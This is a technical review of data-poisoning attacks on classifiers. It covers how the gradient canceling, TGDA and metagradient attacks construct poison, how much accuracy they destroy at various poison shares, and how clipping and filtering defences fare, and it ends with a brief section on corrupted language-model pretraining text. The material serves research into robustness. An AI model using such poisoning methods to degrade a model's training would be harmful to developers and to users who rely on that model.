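Suya, Zhang and colleagues studied an attacker who can only add examples, which is closer to indiscriminate poisoning in practice, in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023). They argue that the Lethal Dose Conjecture can be too pessimistic for such attacks, and that n is usually unknown.

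One of their theorems shows that, at a fixed ratio, the damage from the best possible attack approaches a constant as the clean set grows. This holds for linear models with a strongly convex loss and a few other regularity conditions. For a typical linear classifier, the upper bound on the distance from that constant shrinks at least as fast as N^(−1/4), so 10,000 times as much data cuts the bound at least tenfold. Once the training set is large, the damage depends on the ratio and the data distribution, and hardly at all on N.

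They calculate the constant exactly for a simple case with one-dimensional inputs. The two classes are normal distributions with the same spread, and poison must lie between −u and u. The classifier can move its boundary and choose which side to call positive. The attacker does best by putting all the poison at −u and u, with the wrong labels. This poison can shift the boundary or, if u is large enough, make the classifier swap which side it calls positive.

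Suppose the class averages are at −2 and 2 and the standard deviation is 1. The clean error is 2.28%. At a poison ratio of 3%, their formula gives these results:

- If u is below about 96, the best attack can only shift the boundary, and the error rises to 2.36%.
- If u is above about 96, the classifier swaps the sides, and the error rises to 97.7%.

If poisoned inputs must stay between −5 and 5, swapping the sides takes a poison ratio of about 49%. A ratio of 3% can be nearly harmless or devastating, depending on how extreme the poisoned inputs are allowed to be. The training set size N has no effect in this case.

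For general data, Suya and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error of the poisoned model. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, so the poisoned model's total loss can't exceed the clean model's total loss on the same mix of clean and poisoned data. The clean model's total loss on that mix is at most its loss on the clean data plus ε_d times the largest loss it could have on any permitted poisoned example. The limit is low when the clean model separates the classes well and the attacker is tightly constrained.

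They compared these factors with experiments on a linear support vector machine, using the strongest of several known attacks at a poisoning ratio of 3%. In the table, the gap is the distance between the two class averages, the spread is the standard deviation within classes, and the room is the width of the region where poison may lie, all measured along the direction of the clean model's weights.

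| Dataset | Clean error (%) | Rise in error (points) | Gap ÷ spread | Gap ÷ room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult (income from census data) | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 against 9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish (photographs of dogs and fish) | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (spam emails) | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The rise in error is 13 times larger on Enron than on the digits 1 and 7, at the same poisoning ratio and with the same type of model. Clean error doesn't explain the difference, since Adult has by far the highest clean error and is among the hardest to poison.

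This is a correlation across a handful of datasets, and a better attack than the known ones could change the figures. Experiments that deliberately changed the factors provide some further evidence, though. Filtering extreme points out of Enron, which leaves less room for the poison, reduced the rise in error from 31.9 to 25.6 percentage points. In another test, Suya and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell trucks from ships using features from image networks of varying quality. Better features separated the classes more clearly, and the same poison budget did less damage.

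## How fast does accuracy fall as image classifiers receive more poison?

In most published results, an image classifier's accuracy falls steeply at first and then levels off as the share of poison grows. In the strongest results from 2023, a poison ratio of 3% cut a common network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by nearly 14 percentage points, and raising the ratio to 100% cut it by fewer than 5 more. But part of this levelling-off comes from how the attack works. A weaker attack on the same network did most of its damage above a ratio of 10%.

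### How the experiments work

Most of the measurements come from the two papers by Lu, Kamath and Yu, published in 2022 and 2023. In the main experiments the clean set stays the same and only the amount of poison changes. Lu and colleagues used three image collections in 2023:

| Collection | Clean images | Poison at 3% | Poison at 10% | Poison at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits, 10 classes) | 42,000 | 1,260 | 4,200 | 42,000 |
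| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 35,000 | 1,050 | 3,500 | 35,000 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs, 200 classes) | 100,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

For each attack and poison ratio, the model was retrained from scratch with the same random starting weights, so differences in those weights can't explain why one attack beat another. The attacker knew everything except the test images (training-only knowledge).

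Small differences in accuracy are still somewhat uncertain. In 2022, Lu and colleagues repeated one attack on CIFAR-10 three times and got drops that varied by only about 0.03 points. But an older attack in the same paper appeared to raise a digit classifier's accuracy by 0.42 points. The 2023 results are single figures with no measure of spread.

### Four ways to make the poison

In these tests, label flipping adds mislabeled copies of training images. For MNIST, the 2022 paper relabeled each digit as 10 minus the digit, so a 3 became a 7.

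Total gradient descent ascent (TGDA) treats poisoning as a game in which the attacker moves first and the learner responds. The attacker trains a neural network that turns clean images into poisoned ones. In each round, the attacker adjusts this network to raise the learner's loss on held-out images, taking into account how the learner's parameters will shift in response. The learner then takes 20 training steps on the clean and poisoned data combined. The attack was weaker when the learner went first, lowering a convolutional network's accuracy on MNIST by 0.47 points instead of 1.11.

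Gradient matching began as a targeted attack. The attacker takes a model trained on clean data and calculates the gradient that would push it towards wrong answers, using the loss −log(1 − p) instead of the usual −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. The attacker then adjusts the poisoned images until their ordinary training gradient points in the same direction, though its size may differ. The attacker doesn't choose in advance which parameters training should reach.

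Gradient canceling does have one. The attacker first corrupts the weights of a clean model directly, within a limit on how far they may move, to find target parameters with low accuracy. The attacker then adjusts the poisoned images to minimise

½ ‖g(μ) + ε_d · g(ν)‖²

which is zero when the clean and poisoned gradients cancel at the target. Training from a random start may still end somewhere else, so the accuracy after retraining is the real test.

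TGDA and gradient canceling both change the pixels of ordinary training images but keep the correct labels, so a developer who checked only the labels would find nothing wrong.

### The measured drops

The clean models scored 94.95% on CIFAR-10 (ResNet-18), 99.13% on MNIST (a small convolutional network) and 66.65% on TinyImageNet (ResNet-34, a deeper relative of ResNet-18). These are the accuracy drops that Lu and colleagues reported in 2023, in percentage points:

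| Data and model | Attack | 3% | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Gradient canceling | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 |
| | TGDA | 5.54 | 6.28 | 17.21 |
| | Gradient matching | 6.01 | 7.62 | 9.80 |
| MNIST, convolutional | Gradient canceling | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 |
| | TGDA | 1.11 | 1.31 | 4.76 |
| | Gradient matching | 2.01 | 3.80 | 6.94 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | Gradient canceling | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 |
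| | TGDA | 4.42 | 6.52 | 14.33 |
| | Gradient matching | 5.53 | 7.72 | 10.85 |

Gradient canceling did the most damage in every case. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy by about 8 points more than TGDA at a poison ratio of 3% and about 10 points more at 10%, but only about 1 point more at 100%.

With 3% poison, gradient canceling lowered the accuracy of both the CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet models by about 13 percentage points. The CIFAR-10 model made 3.7 times as many mistakes as before, but the TinyImageNet model made only 1.4 times as many, because it was wrong on a third of the test images before poisoning. The MNIST network lost less accuracy than either but made 12 times as many mistakes as before.

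Simpler models sometimes lost more accuracy. Under the gradient canceling attack on MNIST, logistic regression lost 23 points at a 3% poison ratio and 64 points at 10%, far more than either neural network. The small fully connected network lost 6.10, 9.77 and 12.05 points at the three poison ratios.

Label flipping barely affected the neural networks. With poison equal to 3% of the clean data, Lu and colleagues measured accuracy drops of 0.05 points for the fully connected network on MNIST, 0.01 for the convolutional one and 0.16 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Logistic regression lost 1.52 points. Even when the poison equaled the clean data in size, so that half of all training labels came from the attacker, the two MNIST networks lost only 0.1 and 0.07 points.

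Those last two drops are too small to have come from the rule that turns every 3 into a 7. Under that rule, a ratio of 100% would give pictures of a 3 equal numbers of the labels "3" and "7", and the network would have no basis for choosing between them. The wrong labels in this test were probably random. If they were spread evenly over the other nine digits, each wrong digit would make up about 5.6% of the labels on pictures of a 3, against 50% for the right one. The right label would still be by far the most common, much as it is under random classification noise. The result therefore applies to careless or random mislabelling, and an attacker who always mislabels a digit in the same way could do far more damage at this ratio.

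### How much does each further point of poison cost?

At ratios of 3%, 10% and 100%, poison makes up 2.9%, 9.1% and 50% of the training set. The marginal damage is the increase in damage divided by the increase in this share. For example, going from a ratio of 3% to 10% raises the share by 6.2 points, and gradient canceling lowers ResNet-18's accuracy by another 2.67 points, so the marginal damage is 0.43 points of accuracy per point of share.

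| Data | Attack | Share 0 to 2.9% | 2.9% to 9.1% | 9.1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient canceling | 4.71 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| | TGDA | 1.90 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| | Gradient matching | 2.06 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| MNIST | Gradient canceling | 3.28 | 1.71 | 0.09 |
| | TGDA | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| | Gradient matching | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| TinyImageNet | Gradient canceling | 4.54 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
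| | TGDA | 1.52 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| | Gradient matching | 1.90 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

Gradient canceling and gradient matching have diminishing returns on all three datasets, but TGDA does only on TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, TGDA's damage per added unit of poison falls sharply after the first 2.9% of poison and then more than doubles.

The size of that rebound depends on whether poison is measured by its share of the training set or by the number of images. On CIFAR-10, TGDA lowered accuracy by 0.30 points per thousand poisoned images as the ratio of poisoned to clean images rose from 3% to 10%, and by 0.35 points per thousand as it rose from 10% to 100%. That increase is only 15%, so it would matter little to an attacker who pays for each image. The rebound is larger when measured by share because going from a ratio of 10% to 100% multiplies the number of poisoned images by ten but their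 share by only 5.5.

TGDA probably does little damage at intermediate poison budgets because it fails to find good poison, not because the network resists poisoning. At 10% poison, gradient canceling lowered the same network's accuracy by 16.40 points, compared with 6.28 for TGDA, so much more effective poison existed. TGDA was also cruder on ResNet-18 than on the small networks. To make the computation feasible in 2022, Lu and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 data into eight parts and built poison for each part separately.

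Each curve has only three ratios, so the last column averages over a wide range and can't show where the curve flattens. MNIST has one more measurement near the low end, because Lu and colleagues also ran gradient canceling at 0.8% to test a defence. The convolutional network lost 2.77 points of accuracy there, or 3.5 points for each percentage point of poison share. Between 0.8% and 3%, it lost another 3.2 points for each percentage point. The damage was therefore close to proportional to the share up to about 3%, and the curve flattened after that.

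If damage had grown with the square of the poison share over this range, the drop at 0.8% would have been about 0.7 points instead of 2.77. The larger drop doesn't contradict the quadratic law, because the measure here is accuracy and the attacker designs new poison for every ratio. But extrapolating quadratically from the drop at 3% would badly underestimate the damage from this attack at small budgets.

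### Why does gradient canceling level off?

Gradient canceling is designed to reproduce a particular bad model, so it normally can't do much more damage than that model would. For ResNet-18, the target parameters lower accuracy by 21.69 points. The attack reached 63% of that damage at a ratio of 3%, 76% at 10%, 85% at 100%, and 92% at 129%, which is the threshold τ for this target. After the ratio reached 10%, adding more poison could lower accuracy by only another 5.3 points.

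The MNIST convolutional network follows the same pattern. Its target lowered accuracy by 24.78 points, and the attack achieved 39%, 81% and 96% of that drop at the three ratios.

The MNIST target came from changing a clean model's weights by up to half their overall size, but much more damaging targets exist. When Lu and colleagues allowed a change as large as the weights themselves, the corrupted network lost 86 points of accuracy. More damaging targets usually have higher thresholds, so they need more poison. To choose a target, the researchers made a series of corrupted models, discarded those that gradient canceling couldn't approximately reach near the threshold, and picked the one that lost the most accuracy on validation images. They used that target at all three poison ratios in the main comparison. An attacker with a 3% budget would probably want a different target from one with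 a 100% budget, so the curve doesn't show the best attack at each budget.

They also tried halving all of the target's weights. The halved target is as inaccurate as the original but less confident, and its threshold is roughly half as high.

| MNIST model | Target | 3% | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Original | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 |
| | Halved | 44.11 | 67.22 | 79.55 |
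| Fully connected | Original | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 |
| | Halved | 9.29 | 11.01 | 15.33 |
| Convolutional | Original | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 |
| | Halved | 12.03 | 21.55 | 24.56 |

The halved target did more damage in every case. With 3% poison, it nearly doubled the accuracy drop for logistic regression and increased it by about half for the fully connected network. The extra damage was smaller at 10%, so the halved target made the curves steeper at the start and flatter afterwards.

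The target's damage is a good guide to where the curve will level off, but it isn't a strict limit. In one entry, the target for logistic regression lowers accuracy by 70.87 points, but training on the poison lowered it by 79.55. Retraining doesn't reproduce the target exactly, and in this case it produced a less accurate model.

In another experiment, Lu and colleagues gave gradient canceling a poor target by using it to reproduce the weak models that TGDA had produced at a ratio of 100%. At 3%, this lowered accuracy by 2.66 points for logistic regression, 1.39 for the fully connected network and 0.98 for the convolutional network. TGDA itself had lowered accuracy slightly more, by 2.79, 1.50 and 1.11 points. Most of gradient canceling's advantage on MNIST therefore seems to come from targeting a worse model rather than from a better way of building poison for a given target.

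So the plateau is partly due to the attack. It is hard to say how much is due to the network, because that would require knowing the best possible poison at each ratio.

### When poison takes the place of clean images

Replacing a little clean data with poison, rather than just adding the poison, makes hardly any difference to the damage. In one MNIST test with 3% poison, Lu and colleagues removed enough random clean images to keep the training set at its original size. The convolutional network's accuracy drop went from 9.55 to 9.62 points, and the drops for the other two models changed by at most 0.25 points. An attacker who could choose which clean images to remove might do more damage.

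Replacing most of the data gives a very different curve. In 2022, Lu and colleagues perturbed a growing share of the CIFAR-10 training data with a simplified version of TGDA and trained ResNet-18 on the result:

| Share perturbed | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop (points) | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 9.2 | 78.3 |

Poisoning the last fifth of the training data lowers test accuracy by 69 points, more than seven times the drop from poisoning the first four-fifths. An existing method for making unlearnable examples gave almost the same curve. When a fifth of the images are clean, the network can learn from those and still classify about 86% of test images correctly.

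The simplified attack raises the loss on the training data rather than on held-out clean images, so it makes the data hard to learn from but doesn't push the model towards mistakes. This is enough when no clean data remains, but perturbing 60% of the data lowered accuracy by only 3.1 points, while the full TGDA attack lowered it by 17.21 points with a smaller share of 50%.

### Clipping and filtering

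The MNIST drops above come from poisoned images whose pixel values can lie outside the range of the clean images. An ordinary image file can't store such values, so an attacker couldn't publish these images on the web unchanged. Clipping forces every pixel back into the clean range.

Lu and colleagues tested clipping together with Sever, a defence that looks for examples with unusual gradients. Sever finds the direction in which the training gradients vary most, scores each example by how far its gradient extends along it, and removes the highest scorers. The number it removes depends on the poison ratio, which a real developer would have to guess. These are the drops for the convolutional network on MNIST:

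| Gradient canceling poison | 3% | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclipped | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 |
| Clipped | 5.87 | 12.50 | 13.32 |
| Unclipped, after Sever | 5.55 | 16.55 | 21.05 |
| Clipped, after Sever | 4.36 | 11.32 | 12.51 |

Clipping removed around 40% of the damage to this network, nearly half of the damage to the fully connected one, and between 50% and 58% of the damage to logistic regression. The published tests cover only MNIST. If the CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet poison was also unclipped, which seems likely, the 13-point accuracy drops at 3% poison may overstate the damage that real image files could cause.

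Sever works best when there is little poison. It undid 42% of the damage from unclipped poison at a poison ratio of 3%, but only 12% at 100%. Clipped poison is harder to spot because it has no extreme pixel values, and Sever undid only 26% of its damage at 3% and 6% at 100%. Even after clipping and filtering, gradient canceling at 3% lowered accuracy by 4.36 points, about four times the drop from TGDA with no defence.

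Sever removes more of the damage at low poison ratios, which also changes the shape of the curve. Without a defence, unclipped poison lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 7.8 points per percentage point of poison share up to a ratio of 3%, and by 6.6 between 3% and 10%. With Sever, the figures were 4.4 and 7.6, so extra poison did more damage per point in the higher range. The steep start of the usual curves therefore depends partly on the victim not filtering the data.

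Two other defences recovered little accuracy. Against unclipped poison at 3%, removing the examples with the greatest estimated influence on the model recovered 0.98 points for the convolutional network, and training on the worst of several random variations of each image recovered 0.16 points.

Deep Partition Aggregation, the voting defence, reduces the damage from poison but also lowers accuracy on clean data. Lu and colleagues tested it on MNIST at a poison ratio of 0.8%, splitting the data into 1,200 groups. The poison lowered the accuracy of the ordinary convolutional network by 2.77 points and that of the voting models by 1.66. But the voting models were only 95.53% accurate before poisoning, compared with 99.13% for the ordinary network, so they were still less accurate afterwards, at about 93.9% compared with 96.4%. For logistic regression, which needs less data, voting raised accuracy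 under poisoning from 84.1% to 86.7%.

### A stronger attack from 2025

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, poison a model without using target parameters. They treat training as a single calculation from the training data to the trained model's loss on other images. The gradient of that loss with respect to the data, which they call a metagradient, shows how a small change to any poisoned pixel would affect the loss. The attacker uses it to change the pixels in ways that increase the loss.

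Calculating this gradient directly would mean storing every intermediate step of training, which takes terabytes even for MNIST. Engstrom and colleagues instead store a few checkpoints and rerun the training steps between them when needed. They also found that standard training routines often produce infinite or useless gradients, so they modify the routine to make the outcome change more smoothly with the data.

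One attack cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 78% by corrupting 1,000 of the 40,000 training images (2.5%). The claim that it is a tenfold improvement over gradient canceling is based on a comparison in which gradient canceling lowered accuracy only to 91%.

Their 14-point drop is almost the same as the 13.73 points that gradient canceling achieved in the 2023 paper with a similar share of poison. The improvement is large mainly because the older attack did much worse in the new comparison. The clean models in the two papers have accuracies of 92% and 95%, so the training set-ups evidently differ, and gradient canceling may be sensitive to that. Another possible reason is clipping, which limits the poison's pixel values. But if clipping removed about half the damage, as it did on MNIST, gradient canceling would still have lowered accuracy by about 7 points, so clipping alone probably doesn't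 explain the gap.

The new attack also depends on the set-up, since a victim whose training routine is less smooth may be harder to poison this way. It was tested at only one poison share, so the result doesn't show how the damage changes as the share grows. At that share, accuracy fell by 5.6 points per percentage point of poison, a steeper start than any in the 2023 neural network results. Runs at 10% and 100% would be needed to show whether the damage levels off near 20 points, as it did for gradient canceling, or keeps growing because no fixed target limits it.

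## Does the same attack weaken as the training set grows?

Lu and colleagues found in 2022 that two older attacks did less damage as the training set grew, even though the poison ratio stayed at 3%. They concluded that larger training sets appear harder to poison. But both attacks also become harder to carry out on a larger set, and some other attacks get stronger as the set grows.

### Two attacks at a constant 3%

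The task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. MNIST has about 13,000 training images of these two digits, so a 3% ratio allows roughly 390 poisoned images in the full set, 30 in a set of 1,000 and 3 in a set of 100. Because the ratio stayed fixed, the attacks can't have weakened through dilution.

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) introduced one of the attacks, PoisonSVM. It targets the support vector machine, a classifier trained to separate two classes by the widest margin. The attacker copies a training image, mislabels the copy, and calculates how small changes to its pixels would affect the loss on held-out images. The attacker then changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises this loss fastest, retrains the classifier, and repeats until the loss stops rising.

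The other is the back-gradient attack, from *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues, 2017). The attacker simulates a limited number of training steps, then works backwards through them to find how each pixel affected the final loss. Unlike PoisonSVM, this method can be used against neural networks. Both attacks optimise one poisoned example at a time.

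### Early results came from very small sets

Biggio and colleagues trained on just 100 images. In their example runs, a single poisoned image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%, but these runs were unusually successful. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), a later account of the experiment, reports averages over many random training sets. On average, reaching that error required poisoning at least 4–6% of the training data, or four to six images. The error also varied a lot between runs, which Biggio and colleagues attributed to the small training and validation sets.

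Muñoz-González and colleagues used 100 training examples for detecting spam and ransomware, and 1,000 for recognising digits. Poisoning just under 6% of the digit data almost doubled the error of logistic regression.

Lu and colleagues then ran the back-gradient attack on the full MNIST training set, with 42,000 clean images and 1,260 poisoned ones. The table compares it with their own attack, TGDA:

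| Model | Back-gradient: accuracy drop (points) | Back-gradient: hours | TGDA: accuracy drop (points) | TGDA: hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.53 | 27 | 2.79 | 1.1 |
| Fully connected network | 0.37 | 239 | 1.50 | 15 |
| Convolutional network | 0.09 | 2,153 | 1.11 | 75 |

The back-gradient attack took about 90 days of computation and lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 0.09 points. This isn't evidence that the attack weakens as the training set grows, because it had barely worked on a convolutional network with a small training set. When Muñoz-González and colleagues added 10 poisoned images to 1,000 clean ones, using only three of the digits, the network's error rose slightly but not significantly. Under the same conditions, logistic regression's error rose from 2% to 4.3%.

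Logistic regression offers a better comparison. On the full set, 3% poison raised its error by a third, from 7.65% to 10.18%. On 1,000 images, nearly 6% poison almost doubled the error, so 3% might have raised it by about half if damage is proportional to the amount of poison. The attack seems to have weakened, but not dramatically, and differences between the two papers' training procedures could explain some of the gap.

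### Why might a larger set weaken an attack?

**Each poisoned example has less effect in a larger training set.** A linear classifier for MNIST images has 784 weights, one per pixel. With 100 training images, there are at least 684 directions in which these weights can change without affecting the score of any training image. A poisoned image can move the weights in such a direction without raising the loss on the clean data, so the only thing opposing it is any penalty the developer puts on large weights. With 13,000 images, movement in many more directions raises the clean loss, which makes H⁻¹ smaller in the quadratic law. The test loss is also steeper at the clean solution when the clean set is small, so a small amount of poison does more harm.

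**The attacker has more examples to build.** The back-gradient attack took about 1.7 hours to build each poisoned image against the convolutional network. At a fixed ratio of poisoned to clean images, the total time grows roughly with the square of the training set size, because the attacker must build more images and each simulated training step covers more data. Going from 1,000 to 42,000 clean images would multiply the time by nearly 1,800. Lu and colleagues point out that an attack can be practical on a small subset but take prohibitively long on the full set. An attacker with limited time would have to stop optimising earlier.

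**The poison may be less well designed.** Optimising examples one at a time can miss combinations that work well together, and Biggio and colleagues suggested optimising them all at once instead. But designing more examples can also help. In *MetaPoison* (2020), Huang, Geiping and colleagues made 5,000 poisoned images of dogs for a targeted attack. A random 500 of these worked better than 500 images designed as a set of that size.

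Lu and colleagues' comparison across sizes can't separate these causes, since all three change together, but comparing attacks on the same training set isolates the quality of the poison. At 3% poison on the full training set, gradient canceling did about a hundred times as much damage to the convolutional network as the back-gradient attack, and still about 65 times as much with clipped pixel values. So the back-gradient attack failed mainly because it didn't find good poison.

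With 3% poison, gradient canceling lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 23 points, much more than the earlier back-gradient attack and TGDA, which caused similar drops to each other. The main comparisons of TGDA and gradient canceling use only one training set size per dataset, so they don't show whether these stronger attacks also weaken as the set grows.

Poor optimisation may matter less for two-class linear models like those in the comparison across sizes. Suya and colleagues found that the leading attacks on linear models do about equally well on any given dataset, which suggests that they are either close to the best possible attack or share the same weakness. For many linear models, the best attack's damage at a fixed ratio approaches a constant as the training set grows, so if a real attack's damage kept falling well below that constant, the cause would be the attack itself.

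### Attacks that grow stronger

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, tested several targeted and backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10. They kept the poisoned share at 1% while increasing the training set from 500 images (5 poisoned) to 50,000 (500 poisoned). As the set grew, some attacks succeeded less often and others more often. The result doesn't directly apply to overall accuracy, which neither kind of attack aims to lower.

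Zhao and Lao (2020), in *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*, did measure overall accuracy. They started from a network that had already learned CIFAR-10 and had an error of 18.95%, then trained it further on a small poisoned set. Their attack alters images to remove any resemblance to a chosen class, such as "airplane", and then labels them with that class. The network starts to classify everything as an airplane. These are the test errors for training sets of three sizes, counting clean and poisoned images together:

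| Poison share | 100 images | 500 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19.0% | 23.8% | 36.4% |
| 20% | 19.3% | 37.7% | 47.0% |
| 30% | 19.6% | 54.5% | 49.5% |
| 50% | 22.3% | 70.2% | 55.4% |

At poison shares of 10% and 20%, the same attack does far more damage on the larger training sets. Simple label flipping also does more damage as the set grows. At a 50% share, it produces an error of 19.0% with 100 images and 30.1% with 1,000.

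The number of parameter updates probably explains much of this. The network goes through the data 20 times in batches of 128, which is about 20 updates for 100 images, 80 for 500 and 160 for 1,000. After only 20 small updates, the network's parameters have hardly changed, so the poison has had little chance to affect them. Training on all three sets for the same number of updates would test this.

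### How much clean data do random labels require?

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, varied both the size of the training set and the amount of label noise. They kept every clean example and, for each one, added between 1 and 100 examples with random labels, for a poison ratio of up to 10,000%. At that level, 11 of every 101 labels are correct, compared with 10.1 if all were random. A convolutional network trained on the full MNIST set at this ratio still reached 91% accuracy.

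The network needs enough clean examples to learn despite the random labels. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, it needed about 2,000 clean examples when there were 10 random labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. Beyond these sizes, accuracy soon levelled off. Rolnick and colleagues found that the required number of clean examples grows slightly faster than the ratio of random to clean labels.

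The formula for effective sample size predicts almost exactly this. In a two-class problem, half of the random labels are wrong, so the flip rate is η = ½ · ε_d/(1 + ε_d) and 1 − 2η equals 1/(1 + ε_d). The whole training set has N(1 + ε_d) examples, which gives

effective sample size = N(1 + ε_d) · 1/(1 + ε_d)² = N/(1 + ε_d)

To keep this fixed, N must grow in proportion to 1 + ε_d. With ten classes, the formula has a different constant but scales in the same way when the ratio is large.

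| Clean examples N | Random labels m | Ratio m/N | N/(1 + ε_d) | Accuracy on MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20,000 | 10 | 182 | About 90% |
| 10,000 | 500,000 | 50 | 196 | About 90% |
| 2,000 | 100,000 | 50 | 39 | Below 90% |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 | 909 | Above 90% |

The two settings that reach about 90% have nearly equal effective sample sizes. The last two rows, which follow from the thresholds that Rolnick and colleagues measured, both have 100,000 random labels. Raising the number of clean examples from 2,000 to 10,000 takes the network from below 90% to above it. This fivefold increase in clean examples raises the effective sample size 23-fold. At a fixed ratio of 10 random labels per clean example, the same increase raises the effective sample size only fivefold, from 182 to 909.

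Part of the improvement at a fixed poison count comes from having more clean data, which would help even without noise. But 2,000 clean examples are enough for 90% accuracy with 20,000 random labels, so the other 80,000 random labels must do some harm.

*Unified Neural Network Scaling Laws and Scale-time Equivalence* (2024) reports a similar pattern with label noise, which raised the error only over a limited range of training set sizes. With the most data, the noise made almost no difference on MNIST or on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. When training time or model size increased instead, the extra error persisted or grew.

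These results are poor evidence about attackers, because random mistakes largely cancel out when training averages their gradients. Rolnick and colleagues also tried favouring particular wrong labels, at 20 noisy labels per clean one. The network performed about as well as with uniform noise until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the correct one, which is what an attacker would aim for. This robustness also depends on the developer using suitable training settings, and Rolnick and colleagues chose the best of four learning rates at each noise level.

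### Holding the poison count fixed

Zhao and Lao's results also include three unplanned comparisons in which the number of poisoned images stays the same while the training set grows. One compares 100 poisoned images in a training set of 500 (20%) with 100 in a set of 1,000 (10%).

| Poisoned images | Clean images | Parameter updates | Rise in error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 → 450 | 20 → 80 | 3.3 → 4.9 |
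| 100 | 400 → 900 | 80 → 160 | 18.8 → 17.4 |
| 200 | 300 → 800 | 80 → 160 | 45.3 → 28.1 |

Adding 500 clean images cut the damage from 200 poisoned images by 38%, but the damage from 100 by only 7%. With 50 poisoned images, adding clean data slightly increased the damage. The extra updates probably counteracted dilution in all three cases. These results therefore don't test the 1/N² prediction, which concerns loss after training has converged.

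Without a direct test at a fixed count, the alternative is to take a curve of damage against ratio at one training set size and read off the ratio that the fixed count would have at a larger size. This works only under certain conditions:

- The damage at a given ratio is the same at both sizes, or the change is known.
- The curve includes ratios as low as the one the fixed count will have.
- The attacker's poison is equally well designed at both sizes.
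- The developer trains both models to a comparable point.

In the earlier example, 1,050 poisoned images among a million clean ones make up about 0.1% of the training set. That is well below the smallest share on the published CIFAR-10 curve, at which gradient canceling lowers ResNet-18's accuracy by nearly 14 points. Scaled down from that point, the accuracy drop would be about 0.5 points if damage is proportional to the share, or about 0.02 points if it is proportional to the square of the share. Both figures would halve if the attack were also only half as effective at any given share in the larger set.

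The poison count also has to exclude duplicates. Zhao and Lao trained a network on one poisoned image at a low learning rate and got a test error of 54.8%. With 100 or 500 copies of that image instead, the error was only 41.1%.

### Why comparing datasets doesn't settle it

At a 3% poison ratio, gradient canceling lowers accuracy by almost the same amount on TinyImageNet as on CIFAR-10. This might suggest that nearly tripling the training set makes no difference to the damage when the ratio is fixed.

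But TinyImageNet, though larger overall, has 20 times as many classes and only 500 images per class, compared with 3,500 for CIFAR-10. The networks and clean accuracies also differ. MNIST and CIFAR-10 are similar in size, yet Lu and colleagues found MNIST harder to poison with TGDA. With linear models, Suya and colleagues found even larger differences between datasets at the same ratio. These other differences could easily hide any effect of size.

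A proper test would use one dataset and change only the number of clean and poisoned images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a researcher could keep 10,000 for validation and train on up to 40,000. The table gives the poison ratio for each combination:

| | N = 400 | N = 4,000 | N = 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 12 | 3% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| m = 120 | 30% | 3% | 0.3% |
| m = 1,200 | 300% | 30% | 3% |

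Each column shows the effect of adding poison to the same clean set, and each row shows the effect of adding clean data to a fixed amount of poison. The poison ratio stays at 3% along the diagonal from top left to bottom right. The smaller clean sets should be subsets of the larger ones, with the same proportion of each class. *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (2025) uses nested sets like these to study corrupted text.

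A researcher could run the whole grid twice to separate the effect of clean data from the quality of the poison. In the first run, the attacker would design new poison for each combination, with the same effort per image and enough time for the attack to stop improving. In the second, the attacker would design 1,200 images once and draw random subsets of 120 and 12 from them. If the attack weakened along the diagonal only in the first run, poor optimisation would be the likely cause.

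The amount of training also matters. If every model makes the same number of passes through its data, models with larger training sets get more updates, and if the number of updates is fixed instead, they make fewer passes. Running the experiment both ways would show whether a result like Zhao and Lao's comes from the data or from longer training.

The smallest training sets would need many repetitions because results from a few hundred images vary so much. With 12 poisoned images among 40,000 (0.03%), the effect could be hard to detect because it is so small. If damage is proportional to the poisoned share, a 14-point drop in accuracy at 3% would shrink to about 0.14 points at 0.03%, so the researcher should average many runs and measure excess loss as well as accuracy.

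## How does a language model's overall quality fall as its pretraining data is corrupted?

A language model's perplexity on clean text rises roughly as a power of the poisoned share of its pretraining text. Halder and colleagues found that the exponent need not be a whole number and changes during training. Subramanyam and colleagues studied how much extra data a developer would need to make up for corrupted text. Their fitted law implies that the developer would need only enough to replace the samples that the corruption affects, though their largest runs suggest more.

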